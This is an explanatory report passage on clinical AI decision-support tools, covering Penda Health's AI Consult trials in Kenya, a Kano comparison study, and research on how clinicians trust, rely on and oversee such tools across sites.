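In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with automatic checks (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). AI Consult reads the notes whenever a clinician finishes one of five parts of the record (the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medications). A green tick means that the AI has no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning appears in a pop-up window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can leave the decision unchanged.

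NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in Nairobi. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The AI tool displayed a yellow warning about his raised heart rate and suggested checking his heart. Njeri listened, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

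Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. At first it ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Another early design ran a new check each time a clinician closed a red warning, even if the next part of the notes was only half written. This could set off a series of inappropriate red warnings until engineers fixed it. Penda added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen kept waiting in case a warning was coming.

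One fault appeared only in live use, when so many people were using the AI at once that its responses often arrived too late to be useful. Penda's team discovered this by watching clinicians at work in every clinic, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. A new site with slower computers or a weaker internet connection could have the same problem, even with excellent staff and software.

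The severity thresholds also needed adjusting. Penda sets them in a prompt, written instructions to the model that describe what deserves a red, yellow or green response and give examples. AI Consult has no numerical score like the one the Manila screening team raised from 28 to 32. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red warning. Gaps in the patient's history did too at first, but Penda relaxed that rule because obeying every warning would have required staff to change their note-taking too much. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions another adjustment, made because the AI was flagging missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

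These rules reflect Penda's normal practice, so they may be wrong elsewhere. A clinic that does measure children's blood pressure would want the warning back. To adapt AI Consult, a new site would have to rewrite the instructions and test how the model responded, since the effects are less predictable than those of changing a number. It might have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model.

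### Coaching and the warnings left in red

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the AI ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have shown. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits.

Managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last response on any part of the record was still red. If a clinician changed a decision after a warning, AI Consult checked the notes again, and the colour would usually change to yellow or green. The rate therefore includes both deliberate overrides and warnings that the clinician never properly read.

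At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the warnings left about as many problems unresolved as those who couldn't. Penda's managers reviewed the red warnings and found most sound. Some clinicians did not realise how important a red warning was, according to OpenAI. Others wrote up their notes after the patient had collected the medicines. Technical faults also kept red warnings from appearing reliably in the first weeks. During that period, an infant with low oxygen died after the AI had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and a further check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

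In March Penda began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic, known as peer champions, showed others how they used the tool and gave weekly coaching. Training sessions went through real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red warning and improved a patient's care. Penda asked staff to write notes during the visit, so that advice arrived while they could still use it. It also sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and showed how it compared with their peers' rates. The ranking surprised many of them. Managers publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

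The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at about 40% among those who did not. To check whether care had also improved, 108 physicians rated 5,666 sampled visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI. Clinicians with the AI made fewer errors than those without, and the difference was generally larger after coaching began.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI in the first month | Reduction with AI during coaching |
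|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Coaching probably helped, but the size of its effect can't be measured from this study. Penda also made the AI faster and improved its instructions in the first month, clinicians gained practice, and no clinics continued without coaching for comparison. The estimates are also imprecise. The reduction in treatment errors could plausibly have been as high as 11.1% in the first month and as low as 6.8% afterwards. OpenAI, which makes the language model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

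Even so, the first month shows the risk of buying the software without the follow-up. Clinicians left more than a third of visits in red, although the clinics had a well-developed quality programme and a tool designed with their own staff. Follow-up also needs good data systems. Penda's managers could view the AI's responses and the final notes for more than 8,000 checks a day, which many clinics could not do.

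One weakness of the left-in-red rate as a measure of oversight is that it improves whenever clinicians clear the AI's warnings, whether or not the AI is right. In visits where the diagnosis was left in red, the physicians found a diagnostic error 46% of the time, compared with 21% where it was green. The diagnosis warnings were therefore informative, but more than half of those left unresolved concerned diagnoses that the physicians found acceptable. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% regardless of colour. A manager who pushed clinicians to clear every red warning would lower the false rejection rate but could also lower the catch rate.

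By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with access to the AI had a left-in-red rate of zero. They may have been good at fixing real problems or just done whatever the AI suggested. To find out which, Penda would need to check how they responded to warnings that were wrong. The clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had lost interest.

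Clinicians also learned to avoid triggering warnings. Among those who saw the warnings, the share of visits in which the AI's first response on any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Staff at a new site would not yet have learned this, so the site should expect more red warnings than Penda had by April, and its clinicians would need time to deal with them. At Penda, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the AI and 13.0 without it.

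### What the randomised trial found

Four days after that study ended, Penda's clinics began a trial to test whether the AI helped patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

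Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. But the groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% in the other. After the team adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The team had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures and could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Clinicians with the AI wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

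The trial also has the most detailed data on how clinicians handled the red warnings. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of them and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 195 of the 1,000 warnings, partly followed 573, and did not follow 232.

These totals put the false rejection rate between 16% and 25%, counting only complete rejections. If the 232 rejected warnings included all 82 that the panel rated neutral or worse, clinicians rejected 150 of the 918 good ones, which gives the lower figure. If all 232 were good, the rate was 25%. The catch rate can't be calculated from these totals because it depends on what clinicians did with the 42 unsafe warnings. Even with that information, it would be a rough figure because there were so few unsafe warnings.

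The panel considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' responses justified. Clinicians rejected 232 warnings outright, so rejections can't account for most of the 716 responses that the panel found unjustified. At least 289 of the 573 responses that followed the advice in part must have been unjustified, even if the panel objected to every response that followed it in full. If the panel approved of all the full acceptances, the minimum rises to 484. Clinicians seem to have acted on many warnings without doing everything the panel thought necessary. If a log recorded only whether the clinician changed something, these cases would look like successful oversight.

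The panel may have been too harsh. It judged the responses alongside the AI's advice, which could have made that advice seem more obviously right than it did during a busy clinic. Experts also disagree about such cases. In the earlier study, agreement between two physicians rating the same visit for treatment errors was only 0.22, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

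The trial can't show whether the benefits of coaching last. To reflect ordinary practice, the organisers introduced no extra incentives to use the tool, but Penda had been coaching staff only days earlier. They also measured clinicians' responses by expert review instead of tracking the left-in-red rate. A later study would have to track that rate for months after coaching stopped.

### How much the effect varied between clinics

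Agweyu and colleagues found little sign that AI Consult helped patients at some clinics and harmed them at others, which would have been evidence against moving it even within Penda. Their best estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. They estimated τ (tau), the standard deviation of the effect between clinics on the log odds ratio scale, at 0.22, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.67. A τ of zero would mean that the AI had the same effect at every clinic.

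τ is easier to interpret when converted back into odds. The pooled odds ratio was 0.76, meaning that the odds of treatment failure were 24% lower with the AI. If the clinics' true effects follow a bell curve around that average, about 95% of them lie between 0.76 ÷ e^(1.96τ) and 0.76 × e^(1.96τ).

| Value of τ | Range of odds ratios across clinics | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (lower limit) | 0.75 to 0.78 | Almost the same benefit everywhere |
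| 0.22 (best estimate) | 0.49 to 1.17 | From half the odds of failure to slightly higher odds |
| 0.67 (upper limit) | 0.20 to 2.83 | From a fifth of the odds to almost three times the odds |

The best estimate is encouraging for moves within one network, but the data are compatible with large differences between clinics. There were only 196 treatment failures, about 12 per clinic, which is too few to measure the effect at any single clinic. The table also uses 0.76 as the exact average, but the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.12, and a prediction for a new clinic would have to include that uncertainty too.

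A low τ is also weak evidence about oversight itself, because it describes what happened to patients. Most people who visit these clinics get better whatever the clinician does, so clinicians at one clinic could ignore twice as many good warnings as those at another without a visible difference in treatment failures. The closest evidence on staff behaviour comes from the first version, in which use of the button differed by at least 40 percentage points between clinics. Automatic checks removed that source of variation, but clinics may still differ in how carefully staff read the warnings.

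The clinics were also hardly independent of each other. They shared managers, training, treatment guidelines and a records system, and some clinical officers worked at more than one clinic. Penda's results support moving AI Consult between Penda's own clinics, which is the easiest kind of move.

### A second opinion in Kano

The closest comparison from another country is a study at two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a different language-model tool there on 660 patients between January and May 2025. The reviewers were 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and generally work under a nurse or physician.

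Each patient first saw a health worker, who wrote a complete care plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. The AI commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. Neither version affected the patient. A physician examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment, then rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which was which. Many patients also had laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection or anaemia, whether or not anyone had planned to order them. (A software error meant that physicians always saw the original plan first until late February, so their ratings cover only the patients seen after that.)

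In the Kenyan studies, the experts saw only what the clinician had written down. The design addresses this problem because a physician who has examined the patient can notice something the health worker missed that appears in neither the notes nor the AI's output.

Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the AI's comments, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. In 95% of cases, they said the AI had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was only about one percentage point lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, while the number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

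The laboratory results were also mixed. The AI's comments led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests, but also to add 27 tests for anaemia. Only one of these was positive, although 11% of the patients screened had the condition. In one case the AI advised a health worker to wait for a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drugs. That patient would have tested positive, but the mistake shows that a reviewer can respond to sound advice by making a plan worse.

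To see how well the health workers filtered the advice, Abaluck and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to sort the AI's recommendations. On average, the AI suggested 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. Health workers followed 34% of all suggestions.

| Type of suggestion | Followed when it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
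|---|---|---|
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |

If the physician's plan is taken as correct, the overall catch rate was 66% and the false rejection rate was 63%. The two rates would be equal if health workers had chosen at random, so they did little better than chance. They were noticeably more selective about prescriptions and advice to patients. The overall figures were worse partly because the AI made many suggestions about the patient's history and examination, and health workers ignored about three-quarters of those, whether they were good or bad.

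However, the physician's plan is an imperfect standard. Physicians did not order an anaemia test for 45 of the 49 patients whose results turned out to be abnormal. A suggestion to test any of those 45 patients would have counted as moving the plan further from the physician's, even though it was right.

The Kano tool also shows the limits of adapting an AI with written instructions. Its prompt listed the tests available at the clinic, called for brief answers and described high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition. In a sample response published with the prompt, about a patient who had come with a joint problem, the model still put the patient's high blood pressure first and marked it as needing urgent attention. A site that writes its own rules into a prompt therefore has to check whether the model follows them.

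### Why Kenya and Nigeria can't be compared directly

Clinicians in the Kenyan trial at least partly followed 77% of the red warnings, while health workers in Kano followed 34% of suggestions. Almost everything else differed between the two studies as well, so the gap does not show that Nigerian staff were more sceptical of AI.

| | Penda Health, Kenya | Kano, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Clinical officers who treat patients independently | Health workers who usually have a supervisor |
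| Effect of their decision | The patient received the treatment | A physician treated the patient separately |
| Timing of advice | At several points during the visit | After the health worker had written a full plan |
| Guidance to reviewers | Recent coaching to act on red warnings | Training to expect flaws and follow only advice they agreed with |
| Advice counted | Red warnings only | Every suggested change |
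| Standard for good advice | A panel's review of the records | The plan of a physician who had examined the patient |

The guidance to reviewers may be especially important. Penda's managers worried that clinicians were ignoring good advice and pushed them to follow more of it, while the Kano team told health workers to be wary. Each approach could shift both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, so we can't tell from either study how staff would have behaved under the other's instructions. The Kano health workers also handled cases beyond their usual role, and said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician.

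Different ways of measuring quality could also explain why the AI looked more useful in Kenya. In Kano, academic physicians used written records to rate the original and revised plans for 59 patients, chosen mainly because the examining physician had seen a serious problem or a large change between the two plans. They found errors in a smaller share of the revised plans, a drop of 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of only four points, which was not statistically significant. Penda's error rates also came from people reading records, so its improvements might have looked smaller to physicians who had examined the patients. But the academic physicians may have been right. They were more highly trained, and much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose treatment mainly prevents harm years later.

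A fairer comparison would give similar staff in both countries the same tool and the same coaching, and measure the results in the same way. No published study appears to have done this, or to describe AI Consult in routine use outside Kenya. The trial team has published the full prompt, and Penda and its records supplier offer other organisations a demonstration version for a $700 set-up fee and up to $500 a month. A buyer would still have to find its own peer champions and build a system for tracking ignored warnings. It would also need to check local law, because Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, but a regulator in another country might decide differently.

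It is hard to predict whether the tool would do better or worse elsewhere. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the statistician Richard Riley said that the tool's value in richer countries, where standards of care are already high, still needed evaluation. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that poorer clinics might benefit more than Penda did, because Penda's regular audits and feedback had left less room for improvement. But Penda's clinicians could act on much of the AI's advice because they had laboratories, medicines and a reliable records system. A clinic without these might be less able to correct the errors the AI found, even if there were more of them.

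## How clinicians come to trust a tool, and whether trust moves with it

Clinicians at Penda Health seemed to trust the first version of AI Consult. Obong'o and colleagues report that clinicians rated 31% of its responses, and that 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up. But in the visits that the Kenyan physician panel reviewed, clinicians had followed a larger share of the harmful advice than of the helpful advice. A manager who saw only the ratings could not have known how staff were handling the AI's mistakes.

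"Trust" can mean three things here. Stated trust is how much clinicians say they trust the AI in surveys or interviews. Reliance is whether they act on its output. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* that clinicians can fall short of this by over-relying or under-relying on the AI.

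### When more trust helps and when it harms

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured trust and reliance among 223 dermatologists in Germany. The dermatologists judged from images whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. They answered on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers told them the AI was about 80% accurate, and set it to be wrong on five of the 24 images.

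| | Dermatologist wrong at first, AI right | Dermatologist right at first, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,384 | 569 |
| Final answer right | 139 (10%) | 487 (86%) |
| Final answer wrong | 1,245 (90%) | 82 (14%) |

The dermatologists mostly kept their own opinions, which protected them from the AI's errors but also stopped them from correcting their own. Their accuracy, counting answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%. They would have scored 79% by copying the AI every time.

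Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI corrected more of their own mistakes but also gave up more of their correct answers. Their stated trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's answers.

More trust would have helped only if the AI was usually right when it and the clinicians disagreed. In the cases in the table, it was right in 71% of disagreements. If clinicians had followed it in an extra 100 of every 1,000 disagreements, without getting better at spotting its errors, they would have made 71 better decisions and 29 worse ones. If different patients or equipment at a new site meant that the AI was right in only 40% of disagreements, the same extra trust would produce 40 better decisions and 60 worse ones. The same level of trust could therefore help clinicians at one site and lead them to make more mistakes at the other.

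### How TREWS users came to trust it

Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who used TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, at a 285-bed community hospital. Few of them understood how it worked. Some thought it checked each measurement against a fixed limit, as the hospital's previous sepsis alert had done. Their limited understanding did not trouble them, and they did not expect an explanation of the model's logic to change their decisions about a patient.

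The clinicians trusted TREWS mainly because they had watched how it behaved with different kinds of patients, and all of them preferred it to the old alert. One physician recalled that the old alert kept prompting for another lactate test even after a doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. When asked what would persuade them to act on a warning before symptoms appeared, some suggested clinical trials. Others said they would need to see patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

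Many clinicians had started using TREWS because a colleague or department head recommended it, or because they had read about how its developers tested it. An emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled those in the physician's own department. Clinicians also valued being able to question the developers and adjust the alerts' sensitivity to suit their patients. One said that using a tool meant applying its creators' judgement, and so wanted to know their motives.

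Only some of this can move with the software. Staff at a new hospital can read the published studies, but they have not seen the alerts prove right or wrong, and they may never have met the people who recommended the tool. TREWS might also impress them less if their previous alert was better or if they had none.

The interviews took place at one hospital where the tool was already popular, and Henry and colleagues warn that this popularity may not be typical. The interviews also captured only how much clinicians said they trusted the tool. TREWS users dismissed 29% of the correct alerts they answered, so clinicians can trust a tool and still reject many of its correct warnings. Several interviewees worried instead that colleagues would leave decisions to the tool and stop assessing patients themselves.

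### Does understanding the AI create trust?

A survey in Atlanta seems to contradict the TREWS interviews. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from emergency departments and intensive care units, between February and April 2025. Of these, 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its output increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

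The two groups were answering different questions. The TREWS users had worked with one tool for months, while 35 of the 57 clinicians in Atlanta had never used AI in clinical practice and were discussing AI in general. People may believe that an explanation would make them trust a tool, then judge it by its results once they have it. The Atlanta clinicians may also have wanted to know why the AI flagged a particular patient, which is different from understanding the model's calculations.

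Their trust also depended on how sick the patient was. About 75% would trust AI advice on a stable ward patient, 47% on a deteriorating one and 44% on a critically ill patient in intensive care. Clinicians could therefore trust a tool less when it moves from a general ward to intensive care in the same building. Respondents were answering about hypothetical patients, and the researchers did not observe anyone using a tool. Several of the researchers were involved in a trial of an AI alert.

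Even if explanations increase trust, they may not help people judge when to rely on the AI. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. Explanations helped when they made it easier to check the AI's answer than to accept it blindly.

At Geneva University Hospitals, the same team held six workshops with clinicians, patients, students and other staff to find out what they needed to know about an AI before accepting its use. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on how AI explanations work barely changed their demands. They wanted more transparency when the AI had a riskier role, such as recommending treatment, and 84% prioritized human review of automated decisions, more than any other option. The team recommends that other hospitals repeat the process instead of adopting Geneva's answers, because their staff may have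 different concerns.

### Trust that depends on agreement

Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national American network and had an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding in the brain (*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*). About 51% said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading, but only two (3%) said they trusted it when it disagreed.

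Trust of this kind adds little to patient care, because an AI that agrees with the radiologist doesn't change the diagnosis. If radiologists rejected the AI whenever it disagreed with them, they would catch every error they could recognise, but the AI could never alert them to a bleed they had missed. They probably don't always reject it, since about 35% said the tool made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift. Some presumably look again at a marked scan even though they don't trust the mark.

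Measurements of reliance can also be distorted by cases in which the clinician already agreed with the AI. *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024) describes an experiment in which medical students made a choice, saw the AI's advice and chose again. Students who trusted AI more in everyday life were more likely to adopt its advice, but this link was clear only after the researchers excluded cases in which the AI had confirmed the student's first choice. A hospital that counts every match between clinician and AI as reliance could likewise miss a difference in reliance between two sites.

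The teleradiologists had reasons to be sceptical. Only 12 of the 65 considered false alarms infrequent enough to be acceptable, and many blamed them on calcium deposits or image flaws. Twenty said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. Clinicians might trust the same tool more at a trauma centre, where bleeding is more common, than in a network that reads many routine scans.

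Some of the AI's results arrived after the radiologist had dictated the report. One respondent feared that a late result could "frame" them by leaving a record of a warning they had never seen. About a third of respondents felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI. The survey collected opinions from volunteers in one network and did not check them against what the radiologists did.

### Advice that fits the clinic

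Kenyan clinicians could often see when AI Consult's advice did not suit their clinics. In interviews with Obong'o and colleagues, they said it sometimes recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya. It also departed from national protocols on fluids for dehydration and on diabetes medicines, and mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

These mistakes made clinicians less confident in particular pieces of advice, but not in the tool as a whole. Obong'o and colleagues describe such lapses as rare, and found that confidence grew over the eight months. Seven clinicians recalled being sceptical at first or afraid that the AI would replace them, and said that training, help from colleagues and improvements to the tool had changed their minds.

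A clinician who knows that the pharmacy does not stock a drug can immediately reject advice to prescribe it. A wrong diagnosis that fits the notes is harder to spot. Staff who judged the AI by its obvious local mistakes might therefore trust it too much once the developers fixed them, even if its diagnoses did not improve. Nobody has tested this at Penda, but it would be a reason to check diagnoses separately from advice about drugs and tests.

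A move abroad could also undo a tool's fit with the clinic. Penda, for example, tailored its later version of AI Consult to Kenyan guidelines and local diseases, according to Korom and colleagues. A senior cardiologist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected not to trust a tool fully until there was proof that it "works safely in our patients and in our hospital".

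### Whether champions can be replaced

Hospitals often rely on champions like Penda's to vouch for a new tool. Wiesenfeld, Aphinyanaphongs and Nov (2022), in *AI model transferability in healthcare*, argue that a champion's standing often doesn't carry over to another institution and fades quickly when the champion leaves. This can put trust in the tool at risk even where nothing else has changed. They draw on three years of observation, interviews and surveys in a network of several hospitals. Their argument is plausible, but the article is a short commentary and doesn't measure how much trust or reliance falls after a champion leaves.

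If they are right, a new site has to find its own champions. Johns Hopkins and Penda could recruit local clinicians at each site because they employed the staff and ran the programme themselves. Wiesenfeld and colleagues suggest that institutions share training materials and put new champions in touch with experienced ones elsewhere. They also note that it is impractical for a small hospital to have a specialist unit that tests a model and wins support for it.

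Trust may also depend on who supplies the tool. Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026), in *Is accuracy enough?*, studied attitudes to AI in clinical neurophysiology, which measures the electrical activity of the brain and nerves. The patients and clinicians had high trust in institutions but low trust in commercial AI companies. A purchased tool could therefore be harder to trust, since it lacks the home-grown appeal that Sepsis Watch had at Duke.

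A champion can also create misplaced trust. When a department head recommends a tool because of its record at another hospital, staff have a reason to follow it before anyone knows how often it is wrong in their own department.

### National culture and other explanations

Surveys from Saudi Arabia and Atlanta support no firm conclusions about how national culture affects trust in AI, because they asked different questions of different kinds of staff. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, 82% of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia said they trusted AI recommendations, but this figure includes physicians who trusted AI only partially. In the Atlanta survey, 47% found AI reliable.

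Large international surveys about AI have asked patients instead of clinicians. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, about 44% of some 13,500 patients trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis. *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* found broadly similar attitudes in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, but did not include culture or the health system in its analysis. Neither survey shows how a doctor in any of these countries would respond to a wrong answer from an AI.

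*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) presented the same case to people in two countries, which helps to separate nationality from profession. In the case, a fictional doctor was treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

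| Average rating | American public (1,202) | German public (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted non-standard advice | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected non-standard advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the physicians' ratings, evidently a misprint for 6.07.) The German and American public's ratings differed by less than 0.4 points in every row, while German physicians' ratings were 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than the German public's. Profession therefore made more difference than country in this case. However, the physicians all came from academic hospitals and may have been lenient towards a colleague. None were American, so the study can't show whether doctors in the two countries would agree.

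The study is also relevant to liability. American juries decide whether a doctor was negligent, while German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, yet all three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. Fear of a lawsuit could therefore discourage doctors in both countries from rejecting an AI that recommends the usual treatment, even when that treatment is wrong for the patient. But the participants were judging someone else's decision, and doctors might act differently when treating a real patient.

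Seniority has a large effect on how much clinicians rely on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. At those rates, a hospital where 80% of readers were inexperienced and the rest very experienced would get 25% of cases right when the suggestion was wrong, and a hospital with the opposite mix would get 40%. If the hospitals were in different countries, a researcher could easily mistake this gap of 15 percentage points for a cultural difference.

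*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern among nine readers looking for bulges in the brain's arteries. The inexperienced readers considered 63% of the scans unremarkable when they read without AI, but only 23% when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. The very experienced readers considered 63% unremarkable in both cases. However, the more experienced dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study were also less likely to accept correct advice.

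Training does not remove the problem. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

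In a trial of Pakistani physicians, those given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The drop was probably about twice as large in those three cases, because the scores average all six. The trial shows that automation bias also occurs outside Europe and North America, but it can't show whether Pakistani physicians are more or less prone to it than others, because no other country's physicians took the same test. It also can't measure the effect of training or workload, because every participant had taken the same course and had the same amount of time.

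To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would need to give the same cases and the same wrong advice to clinicians in several countries, matched for seniority, training and time pressure. Liability would be harder to match because it varies by country. Many experiments also recruit a narrow group of clinicians. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), for example, tested mostly academic physicians in the United States and calls for research in other regions and practice settings.

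Results from written cases may not carry over to live care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The notes would look much the same whether doctors had checked the assessments carefully or paid them little attention.

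## Whether oversight needs its own validation at each site

Most people who study clinical AI agree that a hospital should test a model on its own patients before relying on it. They disagree about whether the hospital should also test how well its own clinicians catch the model's errors. Some see oversight as a safety control that each site has to show works there. Others think it is enough to validate the model locally and train the staff. A compromise is to test oversight once for each type of site and then check only what differs at the next site of that type. Critics of clinician review think it is too weak a safeguard to rely on and would rather improve the AI or have institutions monitor it.

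### Oversight as a safety control

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, treat human review as a control that needs testing. Their framework is for AI agents in drug development, which help with tasks such as choosing the hospitals for a clinical trial. Under the framework, a company first rates how risky a use would be with no controls, then adds human review as one of the controls and validates it as part of the workflow. This order stops the company from rating a dangerous use as safe just because someone signs off on the result. Testing increases with the AI's autonomy, the possible harm to patients, and how hard its actions are to trace or reverse.

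The framework draws on 113 documents and interviews with 18 experts. Its developers, many of whom work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or the research company IQVIA, have applied it to four tasks, none at the bedside. They say others still need to check whether different organisations get consistent results from it.

The reasoning applies at least as well to hospitals, because reviewers' performance differs so widely. Clinicians who answered TREWS alerts rejected 75% of the false ones, whereas the health workers in Kano followed good and bad suggestions at almost the same rate. A hospital could have either kind of oversight without knowing which. But the two groups had different tools and jobs, so the contrast can't show how much the results of one protocol would vary between similar hospitals.

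A single test would also go out of date, because reviewers change their habits, as the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study had done by the second year. No trial appears to have compared hospitals that tested their oversight with hospitals that did not, so the benefit of testing to patients is plausible but unproven.

### Validating the model and training the staff

An issue brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality recommends a less demanding approach. It advises hospitals to ask vendors for validation data and known failure modes, compare the AI's performance in daily use with the vendor's figures, and teach clinicians when to rely on a tool, when to question it and how to intervene. The brief cites aviation as a precedent. After autopilots changed pilots' work in the 1970s and 1980s, pilots missed warnings, trusted the automation too much and lost manual skills.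 The industry reduced these problems through research, redesign and training.

Aviation therefore only partly supports this approach, since training was one of several remedies. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors still lowered the scores of physicians who had taken a course on evaluating AI output, so training alone did not make them reliable.

AHRQ also wants staff to be able to report outputs that concern them. Such reports can reveal some errors, but nobody reports an error that every reviewer accepts. A hospital with poor oversight could receive few reports and conclude that the AI was working well.

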